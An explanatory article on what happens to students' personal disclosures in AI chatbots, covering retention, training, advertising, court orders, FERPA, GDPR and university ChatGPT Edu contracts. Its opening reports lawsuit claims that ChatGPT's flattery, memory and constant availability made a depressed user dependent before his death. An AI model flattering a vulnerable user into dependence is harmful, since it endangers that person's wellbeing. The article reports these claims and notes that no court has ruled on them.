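No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Shamblin's death or whether its design was defective. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Shamblins', so that one court could manage them together (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request. The order is procedural and contains no findings about the deaths.

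In their motion for coordination, the plaintiffs claim that all eight original cases involve the same dangerous product. They say features such as memory, flattery and constant availability make users psychologically dependent. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the motion "a partisan presentation", as such documents normally are. To win, the parents will have to show that the messages were harmful and probably also that they contributed to their son's death, which is difficult to establish for someone who was already depressed and isolated.

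The litigation has grown since then. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge in July to expect about two dozen cases to grow to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

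## What happens to what students tell a personal chatbot account

Nadia, an invented student, has an essay due on Friday. She opens a chatbot on her phone and types: "I found out last month that I have bipolar disorder and I've missed two weeks. My flatmate Tom is drinking again and punched the kitchen door last night, so I haven't slept. Please write to Dr Evans and ask for another week for my history essay." A minute later she has a polite email to send.

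The email needs only one fact from the message, that she has been ill. The company behind the chatbot now also holds her diagnosis, the names of two other people and an accusation against one of them, who doesn't know about the conversation. She used a personal account, so the company's consumer terms apply rather than a university contract.

### Why students reveal so much

Students tell chatbots more than they would type into a search engine partly because the detail improves the response. A chatbot can use a paragraph about a flatmate to write a more convincing letter, whereas a search engine can do little with it. The chatbot's follow-up questions may also lead students to disclose more.

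Students also feel that a chatbot won't judge them. For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates in November 2025. All were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. The researchers asked about attachment style, which is how a person usually handles closeness. Three students called themselves secure (comfortable relying on a partner), three called themselves avoidant (uneasy about showing vulnerability), and one was a mixture.

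Secure and avoidant students both liked how little was at stake. One said of a partner, "I would tell ChatGPT things I would never tell him." Secure students tended to use ChatGPT alongside the people they already confided in, while avoidant students used it to keep their feelings from a partner. The study had seven participants, recruited through convenience and personal contacts, so it can't show that avoidant students in general reveal more. It also didn't measure how much anyone typed.

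People may not notice how personal their conversations become. Lin and Hou cite research in which 92.9% of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Surveys that rely on memory could miss personal disclosures in the same way.

In HEPI's 2026 survey, privacy worries seemed to hold few students back, but the survey did not compare those worries with what students typed into chatbots.

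Details also build up. In September Nadia might ask about buses from her street, in October about her rowing club, and in November about her medication. None of these messages would identify her by itself, but together they probably would, even if someone removed her name.

### Storage and deletion

If Nadia used ChatGPT, the message stays in her account until she deletes the conversation. OpenAI says it will then remove the conversation within 30 days, unless it needs the data for security, safety or legal reasons or has already separated the conversation from her account for training. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, also allows the company to collect her internet address, device type and the time she used the service.

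Anthropic's undated help page *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for Claude. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. But if human reviewers have looked at a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

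The table sets out the main terms for personal accounts in late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Unless the student opts out | Unless the student opts out | While the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| After the student deletes a chat | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Removal from saved activity, but not of reviewed copies |
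| Longer storage | For security, safety or legal reasons | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if training is on; up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Private mode | Temporary Chat: no training, deletion within 30 days | Incognito: no training | Temporary chat: no training, storage for 72 hours |
| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans | None | Chats not used for ads |

Suppose Nadia sent her message on 1 October 2026 and deleted it on 1 November. OpenAI or Anthropic would normally remove it by 1 December. If she used Gemini and a reviewer read the message in October, Google could keep the reviewed copy until October 2029. If she never deleted the original, Google would delete it automatically in April 2028.

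The private modes protect Nadia better, but she has to choose one before she starts typing. They don't delete the message immediately, and all three companies make exceptions for safety or legal reasons.

If Nadia opened her personal account with her university email, OpenAI may tell the university that she has an account. This wouldn't reveal her chats, but she can avoid it by using a private email address.

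### What the chatbot remembers

Memory features carry information from one conversation into another. In December, Nadia might ask for a revision timetable and get one that allows for the bad nights and medical appointments she mentioned earlier. She may find this helpful, but if she is sharing her screen with a study group, they could see these details too.

Google acknowledges that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. Nadia can ask it "What do you know about me?" to see a summary, then correct the summary or turn the feature off. To stop Gemini using a particular chat for this, she has to delete that chat.

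Users can also choose whether ChatGPT remembers details between chats. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 18 May) treats conversations and saved memories as separate things to delete, so Nadia should check both if she wants ChatGPT to forget the diagnosis.

### Training and human review

Nadia's message may also become training material. OpenAI can use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, the switch is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data Controls.

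Anthropic used to be more restrictive about training on users' chats. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave users of its Free, Pro and Max plans until 28 September 2025 to decide whether it could train on their chats. The company later moved the deadline to 8 October. Its help pages describe training as something users choose to allow, but the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, permits training unless they opt out. A student who clicked through the choice in 2025 may want to check the setting.

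If a student opts out of model training, Anthropic will stop using their old chats for new training, but the data will remain in training already under way and in finished models, according to its page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. A message about a drunken flatmate punching a door could conceivably trigger such a flag.

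Feedback is another exception. If Nadia likes the email and clicks thumbs-up in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, although it removes the link to her user ID before using it. With Gemini, feedback can include the last 24 hours of her chats and any files in them, even if she has turned off "Keep activity". Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

People may read some of these conversations. Anthropic's employees can't access chats by default, but designated safety staff can look at them to enforce the company's rules, and users can consent to access when they give feedback. Google's reviewers, some of them from outside companies, check a subset of Gemini chats for poor or harmful answers. Turning off "Keep activity" stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but reviewers may still see them for safety purposes.

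Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside companies. That would remove Nadia's account details from her message, but the text would still mention "Tom", "Dr Evans" and the history essay. Someone at her university could probably work out who wrote it, though a reviewer elsewhere would have little reason to try. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data in its training material, but its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* still recommends caution with health records.

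Training on Nadia's messages would reveal her diagnosis to an outsider only if a model later reproduced the details in an answer. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal information, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. By contrast, the terms openly allow staff to review messages.

### Advertising

If Nadia uses ChatGPT's free version or the low-cost Go plan, she may see ads, which OpenAI began testing in February 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, 2026). OpenAI chooses the ads partly by matching them to the topic of the conversation and to past chats (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*).

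OpenAI's help page on advertising rules out ads near sensitive topics, including personal health and mental health. Nadia's message should therefore not trigger an ad, but this depends on OpenAI's systems detecting that a request for an extension letter is also about health.

OpenAI says advertisers don't receive a student's conversations, memories or personal details, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. Since its policy of 30 April 2026, however, the company has stated explicitly that advertisers may send it data about users' purchases.

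Nadia can turn off personalised ads, pay for Plus or Pro, or opt out of ads on the free plan in exchange for fewer messages a day. In Europe, OpenAI needs her consent to personalise ads from past chats. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, users who refuse may still see generic ads based on the current chat, their location and the time of day. She would have to go ad-free to stop OpenAI from using her current chat this way.

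Claude has no ads, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) repeats the company's commitment not to sell users' data. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* ("Google Gemini, conversation-based advertising on the way"; Dosi, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind job advert that points to ads based on conversations. The advert suggests that Google may be considering such ads, but does not show that it has started using them.

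### Shared links

Nadia might send her chat to a friend to ask whether the email sounds right. ChatGPT and Gemini let users share a conversation through a link. The friend can forward the link, and anyone who has it can read the page, including the message above the email.

In the summer of 2025, strangers could find some shared ChatGPT conversations through Google. Users who created a link to a chat could tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", with a note in smaller type that it could then appear in web searches. On 30 July, the magazine Fast Company reported that a simple search brought up about 4,500 shared conversations. In some, users discussed addiction, abuse or mental health. The pages did not show account names, but some users had typed details that could identify them.

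OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day, saying it had made it too easy for people to share things by accident, and began working with search engines to remove the results. By then others had made copies, and the news site 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

This exposure was proven, but it was limited to chats for which someone had created a link and ticked the box. Nadia would have avoided it if she had copied only the finished email into a message to her friend. Deleting a link stops new visitors from opening the page, but it does not remove copies already made.

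### Security breaches

A breach could expose chats that a student never meant to share. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have let some see the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. Even the title a chatbot gives a conversation can reveal a student's diagnosis, for example "Extension request for bipolar disorder".

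Education companies have had larger breaches. Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* cites the late 2024 theft of data from PowerSchool, which makes student record systems. The theft shows that organisations holding students' records are worth attacking, and a chat history can contain things that no school record would. But PowerSchool is not a chatbot company, so the case doesn't show that chat histories have leaked on that scale.

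Anthropic encrypts chats when they are sent and stored. This makes stolen files hard to read, but it doesn't help if someone guesses Nadia's password or picks up her unlocked phone. Tom, who lives with her, is more likely to do that than a hacker is to break into the company's servers. She can reduce both risks by using a strong password and deleting old chats. Axios reports that Khan Academy, an education non-profit with its own AI tutor, deletes chats after 365 days.

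### Demands from courts and the police

If the landlord sues Tom over the kitchen door, a lawyer could ask Nadia for messages about that night, including the one she typed into the chatbot, or try to get them from the company.

All three companies hand over data when the law requires it and allow themselves some discretion beyond that. OpenAI may share data to protect someone's safety, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its rules or the law. Anthropic's policy, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. A student can't opt out of these disclosures, but she can delete chats she no longer needs, and a company can't hand them over once it no longer has them. If she expects a lawsuit, however, deleting relevant messages could get her into trouble.

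A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the logs might contain evidence of copying. For several months, students who deleted a conversation or used a temporary chat could no longer count on OpenAI removing it within 30 days.

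The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with the company's promises to users. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The company said only a small legal and security team could access this data.

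In a separate order in November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts, after removing identifying information. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

Even a small sample can include many users. Suppose it contained one conversation in every thousand, chosen at random. A student with 500 conversations in that period would then have this chance of having at least one in the sample:

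1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

That is about 39%, though the lawyers would receive the chat without her account name and under court rules restricting its use. The preservation order led OpenAI only to keep data. The production order went further by giving a limited group of outsiders access to chats, but unlike the shared links, it did not put them on the open web. Nadia's message from October 2026 would fall outside the dates of both orders.

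### Why a chatbot is not a confidential counsellor

If Nadia had told a counsellor about her diagnosis and Tom, the law would usually have protected the conversation better. Counsellors have a professional duty to keep what clients tell them private. In the United States, many conversations with licensed therapists are also privileged, so a court generally can't force the therapist or the patient to reveal them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal cases, reasoning that people need to speak freely for therapy to work.

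A counsellor may have to disclose what a student says if someone is in serious danger, and confidentiality rules vary between states and countries. But a student can ask about the rules at the first appointment, and a counsellor who breaks them can lose their licence.

A general-purpose chatbot has no licence, and talking to it does not make the student a patient. A company's privacy policy is a promise about how it will handle data, and the company can change it. The policy does not give the student a right to keep the conversation out of court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2025 that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist, but that the company could have to produce their conversations in a lawsuit. He thought such conversations should have protection similar to that for conversations with a therapist.

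Personal chats can become evidence, as in the lawsuit over Zane Shamblin's death. His parents are relying on his messages to ChatGPT, and journalists have read some of them. The family wanted the conversation made public, but Nadia might not want her message to appear in a dispute over a tenancy or a place on a course.

### Information about other people

Tom hasn't agreed to any of this. He can't turn off training or delete the message, because those controls are in Nadia's account, and he may never find out the message exists. If he did, he might also object that her description was unfair, or that he hadn't been drinking at all.

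The version of Anthropic's policy reproduced by ConductAtlas makes Nadia responsible for having the necessary rights or permission for what she submits. Few students will ask a flatmate's permission before complaining about them to a chatbot. Google tells Gemini users to respect others' rights, for instance by getting permission before recording people in a live conversation. Such rules shift responsibility to the user but don't give Tom a practical way to protect himself.

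People without accounts do have some rights. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced by a privacy policy for non-users, acknowledged that the company might incidentally process data about them and described how they could ask for access or deletion, but cautioned that these rights were limited. Tom's request would be hard to carry out because the company would have to find one message about a man called Tom among a great many, and answering him might mean revealing part of Nadia's conversation.

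Some optional features collect information about other people in bulk. If Nadia connects her phone's address book to ChatGPT, OpenAI uploads her contacts' details, including those of people who don't use its services. If she connects Gemini to her email, it can process messages that friends wrote only to her.

She could also have left Tom and the diagnosis out of her message. "Please write to my lecturer and ask for another week for medical reasons" would have produced an equally useful email.

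## What a university account protects and what it leaves exposed

If Nadia had typed the same message into a ChatGPT account provided by her university, OpenAI would still store her diagnosis and the story about Tom. But a contract would limit what the company could do with them, and the university would also have some control over the conversation.

### What the contract changes

ChatGPT Edu is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to universities. A student employee who writes for Duke University asked its AI team how an Edu account differs from a personal one, and learned that OpenAI's servers hold the chats from both, but the accounts differ in who has the right to use them.

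The most important promise is that OpenAI won't train its models on students' chats, but universities describe it differently. California State University's contract, as quoted by its student newspaper The Orion, rules out using any customer content to train OpenAI's models or anyone else's. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* adds that OpenAI does not use the content to improve its services. The University of Colorado's announcement mentions only OpenAI's "public" language models, according to Government Technology's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal*.

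Most of the promises are also made to the university. When OpenAI tells customers on its enterprise privacy page, "You own and control your data", the customer is the institution that signed the contract. In *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion piece in The Orion, DeHoyos writes that California State owns what its users type and what ChatGPT produces. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon University's *ChatGPT EDU End User License Agreement* (2025) normally leaves ownership with the user.

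Students log in with their campus username, and administrators choose which features they get. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu* lists switches for web search, recording, and publishing custom chatbots outside the university. The University of Colorado Boulder launched ChatGPT Edu without connectors, which link a chatbot to other services such as email.

Moving to a university account can bring old conversations under the university's rules. The University of Oxford's *FAQs on GenAI tools* recommends that people who already use ChatGPT through their university login merge their chat history into the new workspace, and warns that they can't undo the merge. A student who accepts without thinking could move two years of messages about a relationship into an account meant for coursework.

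### Messages that don't belong in the account

Oxford allows only university-related work in ChatGPT Edu, and Carnegie Mellon limits students to academic purposes. These rules probably allow Nadia's request for an extension but not a midnight conversation about Tom.

Universities also differ in how they treat health information. Colorado tells users not to enter protected health information, and UC Davis prohibits confidential medical information. Both terms come from laws about medical records and may not cover what a student says about her own illness, but few students will know that. Washington University in St. Louis advertises its version as protected under HIPAA, the US health privacy law (WashU).

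Such rules make sense for a hospital researcher with patient files. But a student who follows them may take her most private questions, such as those about a diagnosis, to a free personal account, where they would be less protected than her essay plans are in the university account.

### What the university still collects

Colorado is unusually open about the records it keeps. CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* data page lists the information it collects about each user:

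| Type of record | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, university email address, role, and department and groups if set |
| Account | Identification numbers, creation or invitation date, whether the account is active |
| Activity | First and last active days in the period, number of messages, rank by number of messages |
| Features | Number of custom chatbots, tools and projects used, projects created, credits spent |

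These records could show that Nadia sent more messages last month than almost anyone else on campus, or that she suddenly stopped, but they would not reveal that she has bipolar disorder. A heavy user might just be writing a thesis. The university says it uses the records to understand adoption and fix problems.

The user records are available for a rolling 90 days. The page gives this figure under the heading "How long do we retain Wi-Fi data?", which seems to be left over from another page. OpenAI keeps and deletes the conversations themselves much as it does those in a personal account, and the 90 days don't apply to them.

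Colorado's data page says that its IT staff "cannot view individual conversations", but its FAQ says that staff and faculty can't see chats "except when necessary for legal or compliance purposes". Similarly, the University of Oxford's *Your University GenAI access* says that the university can't see students' chats, but its longer FAQs say that students may have to produce their prompts and the answers in certain investigations.

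OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* states that conversation logs from Edu workspaces are available through its Compliance Platform, including chats that a user has locked with a PIN. The PIN stops a flatmate with Nadia's laptop from reading those chats, but an authorised administrator can still get to them. "Cannot view" therefore describes the ordinary access of university staff, and viewing the chats remains technically possible.

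Oxford says that a limited number of OpenAI staff can also review chats if, for example, the system detects a plan to harm others. The Duke writer's conclusion that nobody at the company or the university will look at the chats is therefore too strong.

### When someone asks for the chats

If Nadia used a university account, a lawyer who wanted her message about the kitchen door could request it from the university as well as from her and OpenAI.

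When the request goes to OpenAI, Colorado's contract requires the company to inform and consult the university from the outset unless the law forbids it, according to Stevens in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*. The university might then object that a request is too broad, which few students could afford to do alone. But Stevens does not say that the university will always tell the student.

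If the request goes to the university, an official can ask campus IT security staff to obtain specific data from OpenAI. Public universities are also subject to open-records laws, which let anyone ask to see government documents. Work produced in ChatGPT Edu may fall under Colorado's law, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026). The University of Colorado says it applies the exceptions that protect individual privacy. Someone is more likely to request a professor's chat about hiring than Nadia's chat.

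The university itself may want the chats. A vice president at Chico State, a California State University campus, told The Orion that the university could access detailed use data to investigate violations of policy or law, meet legal obligations or protect its systems. The university would notify the user unless doing so would compromise an investigation or another substantial interest.

This matters to students because the university also marks their work and can discipline them. If a student is accused of having ChatGPT write an essay, the best evidence for or against her might be in her university account. That account gives her less reason to worry about OpenAI than a personal one would, but more reason to worry about the university.

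A university account can also be exempt from legal demands that cover personal accounts, as ChatGPT Edu was under the 2025 preservation order. That exemption applied to only one lawsuit, and another judge could decide differently.

### Which chats FERPA covers

The main US law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It binds institutions that receive money from the Department of Education, which includes nearly all US universities. It does not bind students, so Nadia can tell any chatbot about her grades or Tom's drinking without violating FERPA. A lecturer who pastes Nadia's marked essay into a personal chatbot account may put the university in breach, because the university is responsible for what its staff disclose.

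FERPA protects "education records", which are records that relate directly to a student and that the university, or someone acting for it, maintains. Nadia's message clearly relates to her, but it is less clear whether the university maintains it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that pupils who mark each other's quizzes do not maintain education records. The Court said "maintain" suggests records kept in a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database.

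OpenAI stores Nadia's chat under a contract with the university, which suggests that the chat is an education record. But she can delete it at any time, and staff might never see it, so it may not be one. It would much more clearly be an education record if the university obtained it for a misconduct case and put it in her file.

The case for treating usage records as education records is stronger than it is for chats, because the university itself collects them under the student's name. But Langevine (2026) warns in a policy memo, *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, that institutions don't always treat activity logs from teaching platforms as education records. He asks the Department of Education for binding rules and independent audits.

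If the law is unclear about what counts as student data, a university's contract with its chatbot supplier can define it. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) counts prompts, memory files and metadata as student data if they relate to an identifiable student. The standard was written for schools, but a university could ask a supplier to agree to the same definition.

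If a chat is an education record, the university generally needs the student's written consent before disclosing it in identifiable form. One exception covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest. An outside company can count as a school official only if it performs a service for which the university would otherwise use its own employees, and the university directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them.

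The promise not to train on chats helps to meet these conditions, because training a commercial model would serve the company's own purposes. A free account that a student opens herself comes with no university contract and no such control. She has chosen to deal with OpenAI herself, and FERPA does not cover the chat unless a copy later enters the university's records.

Another exception covers court orders and subpoenas. The university must normally make a reasonable effort to tell the student before it complies, so that she has time to object. It does not have to tell her if a court has ordered secrecy, for example in a criminal investigation.

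FERPA gives students limited power to enforce its protections. They can inspect their education records, ask for corrections and complain to the Department of Education, which can ultimately withhold funds. The Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they can't sue the university under FERPA itself. The government does not certify products under the law, so a university that calls a chatbot "FERPA-compliant" is describing its own arrangements.

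### Who is responsible under GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the very similar law the UK kept after leaving the EU, protect any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not it belongs in a student file. That includes Nadia's message, her message total and what she said about Tom.

GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A European or UK university that provides a chatbot for study is normally the controller, and the chatbot's supplier is the processor. The university needs a lawful reason for using the data and must explain to students what happens to it. If a student asks for a copy of their data, the university must usually respond within a month.

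The supplier must follow the university's written instructions, keep the data secure and help the university meet its duties. The supplier must also tell the university about any breach, and the university must normally report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Health information has extra protection, so a university that invited students to discuss their illnesses would need a further legal ground for handling the answers.

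A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Training its own models on the chats would clearly count. If it reviews the chats for threats, its role depends on whether the university or the supplier decided on the review and set its rules.

When Nadia uses a personal account, the company is the controller and the university normally isn't involved. GDPR still protects her, but she has to take any request or complaint to the company. Her private chatting is exempt as a personal or household activity, so Tom can't treat her as a business, but the exemption doesn't cover the company.

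The table applies the two laws to the same kinds of data.

| Data | FERPA, at a US university | GDPR, at a European or UK university |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's chat in a personal account | Not covered | Covered; the company is responsible |
| The same chat in a university account | Unclear unless it enters her file | Covered; the university is normally responsible |
| The university's count of her messages | Probably covered | Covered; the university is responsible |
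| Her marked essay, pasted by a lecturer into a personal account | Covered; probably a breach without consent | Covered; the university is responsible for the disclosure |
| Totals that can't identify anyone | Not covered | Not covered |

GDPR also gives students stronger remedies. Nadia could complain to a data protection regulator and, if a breach of the law harmed her, sue for compensation, but she would first have to find out that something had gone wrong.

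### California State's contract

The largest test of these accounts is at California State University, which signed its first contract with OpenAI in January 2025, for about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. In May 2026 it renewed the contract for three years, with an option to cancel each year. The table compares this deal with those of two other public systems.

| Agreement | Term | Price | Intended users |
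|---|---|---|---|
| California State, first contract | January 2025 to June 2026 | $16.9 million in total | 40,000, then 500,000 |
| California State, renewal | Three years from mid-2026 | $13 million a year | Up to 675,000, including recent graduates |
| University of Colorado | Three years from 2026, renewable annually | About $2 million for the first year | Students and staff on four campuses |
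| University of California | December 2026 to December 2027 | $1.2 million a year | Students and staff across the system |

California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* names data privacy as the main reason for choosing OpenAI again. It also cites a price of $1.60 per user, against $8 a month from the nearest competitor. The yearly total shows that the $1.60 is a monthly price too:

$13,000,000 ÷ 675,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $1.60

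That calculation assumes everyone uses the account. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students, roughly 250,000 people, had activated theirs. If that number stayed the same, the university would pay about $4.30 a month per activated account. This is still well below the competitor's price, though some people may have logged in once and never returned.

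A cheap contract can still be a poor use of money. EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* reports that the system faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed. The yearly price is about 9% of those cuts, so cancelling would not have closed the gap but could have paid for some teaching. An article for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) compared the first contract with a proposal to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty at San Francisco State, one of the system's campuses.

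Critics also objected to how the university chose OpenAI. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that the first contract had no competing bids, and that a planning document from December 2024 called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". The university replied that the document showed how thoughtfully it had chosen a supplier. It later told LAist that its advisory committee on generative AI had unanimously recommended renewal (*CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*).

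Despite their price, the university accounts protected only a minority of students. In a survey of more than 94,000 students and staff in autumn 2025, about 84% of students said they used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 21% of all students who answered, said they used the university's version. The vast majority used the free version, some presumably alongside the university's.

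The survey can't show why so many kept using the free version. Some students may not have known about the new account, and others may have been less worried about OpenAI reading their chats than about their university doing so. A no-training clause doesn't cover conversations in a different account.

### Colorado's agreement and the dissent letter

The University of Colorado announced its ChatGPT agreement in February 2026. The system office pays for the first year and each campus must pay for the next two, according to CU Independent (2026), a student news site. Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026) reports a price of $2 million for all three years, but Stevens, the Boulder campus's provost, says the $2 million covers only the first.

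Stevens argues for the deal on the grounds that many people at Boulder were already using ChatGPT. More than 28,000 had opened accounts with a university email address, over 3,000 of them faculty and staff. Others used private addresses that the university couldn't count. In her view, refusing a contract would not stop these people using ChatGPT and would leave them with weaker protection.

By 31 March, more than 700 people had signed a letter of dissent written by students. One of its writers, Aaron Gluck, researches machine learning in education and said he was not necessarily against AI. He worried that OpenAI might still use chats, with names removed, for research or to improve its products. The letter complained that students and staff were "simply required to trust the words of a company".

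Gluck's concern about de-identified data is serious, because neither FERPA nor a narrow promise about training would necessarily prevent the use of that data. The University of California's terms are better worded on this point. Removing the name from a message like Nadia's may also not be enough to hide who wrote it.

The letter also asked for audits that students and faculty could check. Colorado may examine an individual's use in "isolated and limited cases". The agreement does not name the employees who may do so, but the university's FAQ says IT security staff may obtain data for legal or compliance matters. The published list of usage records addresses part of the complaint, but users still cannot verify what OpenAI does with a chat.

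The university had expected to give students access by March but delayed it until 14 August after hearing from faculty governance, according to CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu access goes live for faculty and staff*. Students must now complete a 30-minute training course before they get access. Stevens acknowledged that the system had not consulted faculty, staff and students broadly before it finalised the contract.

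The University of California had the same trouble in November, when its Academic Senate learned of the final decision to sign with OpenAI an hour before the public announcement, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The announcement came three days after California sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure its AI models. The university again answered that people already used the tools and would now have their data protected.

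### Protection or endorsement

Supporters of these contracts argue persuasively that a student who would use ChatGPT anyway is better off if OpenAI can't train on her essays or show her ads beside them. The contract also gives her features that richer classmates may already pay for. Staff at San Diego State looked at ChatGPT accounts opened with university email addresses and found a large gap between those who paid and those who didn't.

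The argument against providing accounts applies most strongly to students who would otherwise have used chatbots little or not at all. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, told EdSource that by providing ChatGPT the university implies it is "fine and safe to use". Faculty at the University of California warned that its deal could signal endorsement of AI "in all courses" (The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026)). Both universities let lecturers decide on the use of AI in coursework, but students may pay more attention to an account activation email than to that policy.

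Supporters reply that refusing a contract also has risks. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at California State, argued that worries about false answers and mental health are a reason for universities to be involved. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State warned that without a contract, staff might paste the university's confidential data into less secure products.

Suppose 800 students in a group of 1,000 already use free accounts. If a contract moves 400 of them to protected accounts and attracts 20 new users, the gain in privacy is probably worth it. If it moves only 100 and attracts 150, the university gains more new chatbot users than existing users with better protection. The new users could benefit from the help, but they would also face any risks of dependence and lost contact that come with it.

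None of the three systems has published figures that separate students who switched to a university account from those who began using chatbots with one. Promotion can increase use, as messages sent to econometrics students in Chile did. But those students had a course-specific chatbot, and many California students ignored the chatbot they were offered. A university could measure how offering accounts affects use by giving some campuses access a semester before others and asking all students about every account they use.

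### Chatbots that universities run themselves

Some universities have built their own chatbots instead of sending everyone to a company's website. The University of Michigan launched U-M GPT in 2023, which passed messages to OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud. HAWK, a German university of applied sciences, built a similar service called HAWKI, which let students use an outside model without opening an account with its maker. With this setup, the company can't see a student's login, but it can still see anything she types about herself.

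The University of California, San Diego, went further and built TritonGPT to run on computers at its own supercomputer centre, so messages don't have to leave the university. The table shows whom a student has to trust under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who receives the text | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | The company | Company staff in some cases |
| University account such as ChatGPT Edu | The company, under contract | Company staff and university officials in limited cases |
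| University service using an outside model | The university and the model's host | Depends on what each of them stores |
| Model on university computers | The university | University staff with access |

Running a model on campus removes the outside company but leaves the university responsible for keeping the software secure, deciding how long to store chats and controlling which staff can open them. Criminals also regularly target universities. Langevine describes how attackers tried to extort Harvard in 2025 in a campaign linked to weaknesses in Oracle's business software.

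If the campus chatbot is slower or gives worse answers, students will probably go back to their personal accounts and lose the university account's privacy protections. Most of the California students went back to theirs even when the university offered them ChatGPT itself.

### Exposures inside university accounts

The clearest reported exposure within ChatGPT Edu involved Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Luc Rocher, a researcher at Oxford, found that thousands of people at a university could see the names of coding projects that colleagues had connected to ChatGPT. They could also see how often someone had used ChatGPT on a project and when the conversations began (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities*). The problem affected several universities.

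Nobody gained unauthorised access to private code, and the information stayed inside each institution. But from this information Rocher worked out that a student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, and the student confirmed it. Rocher reported the problem to Oxford and OpenAI, then went to the magazine Fast Company because he thought their response was inadequate.

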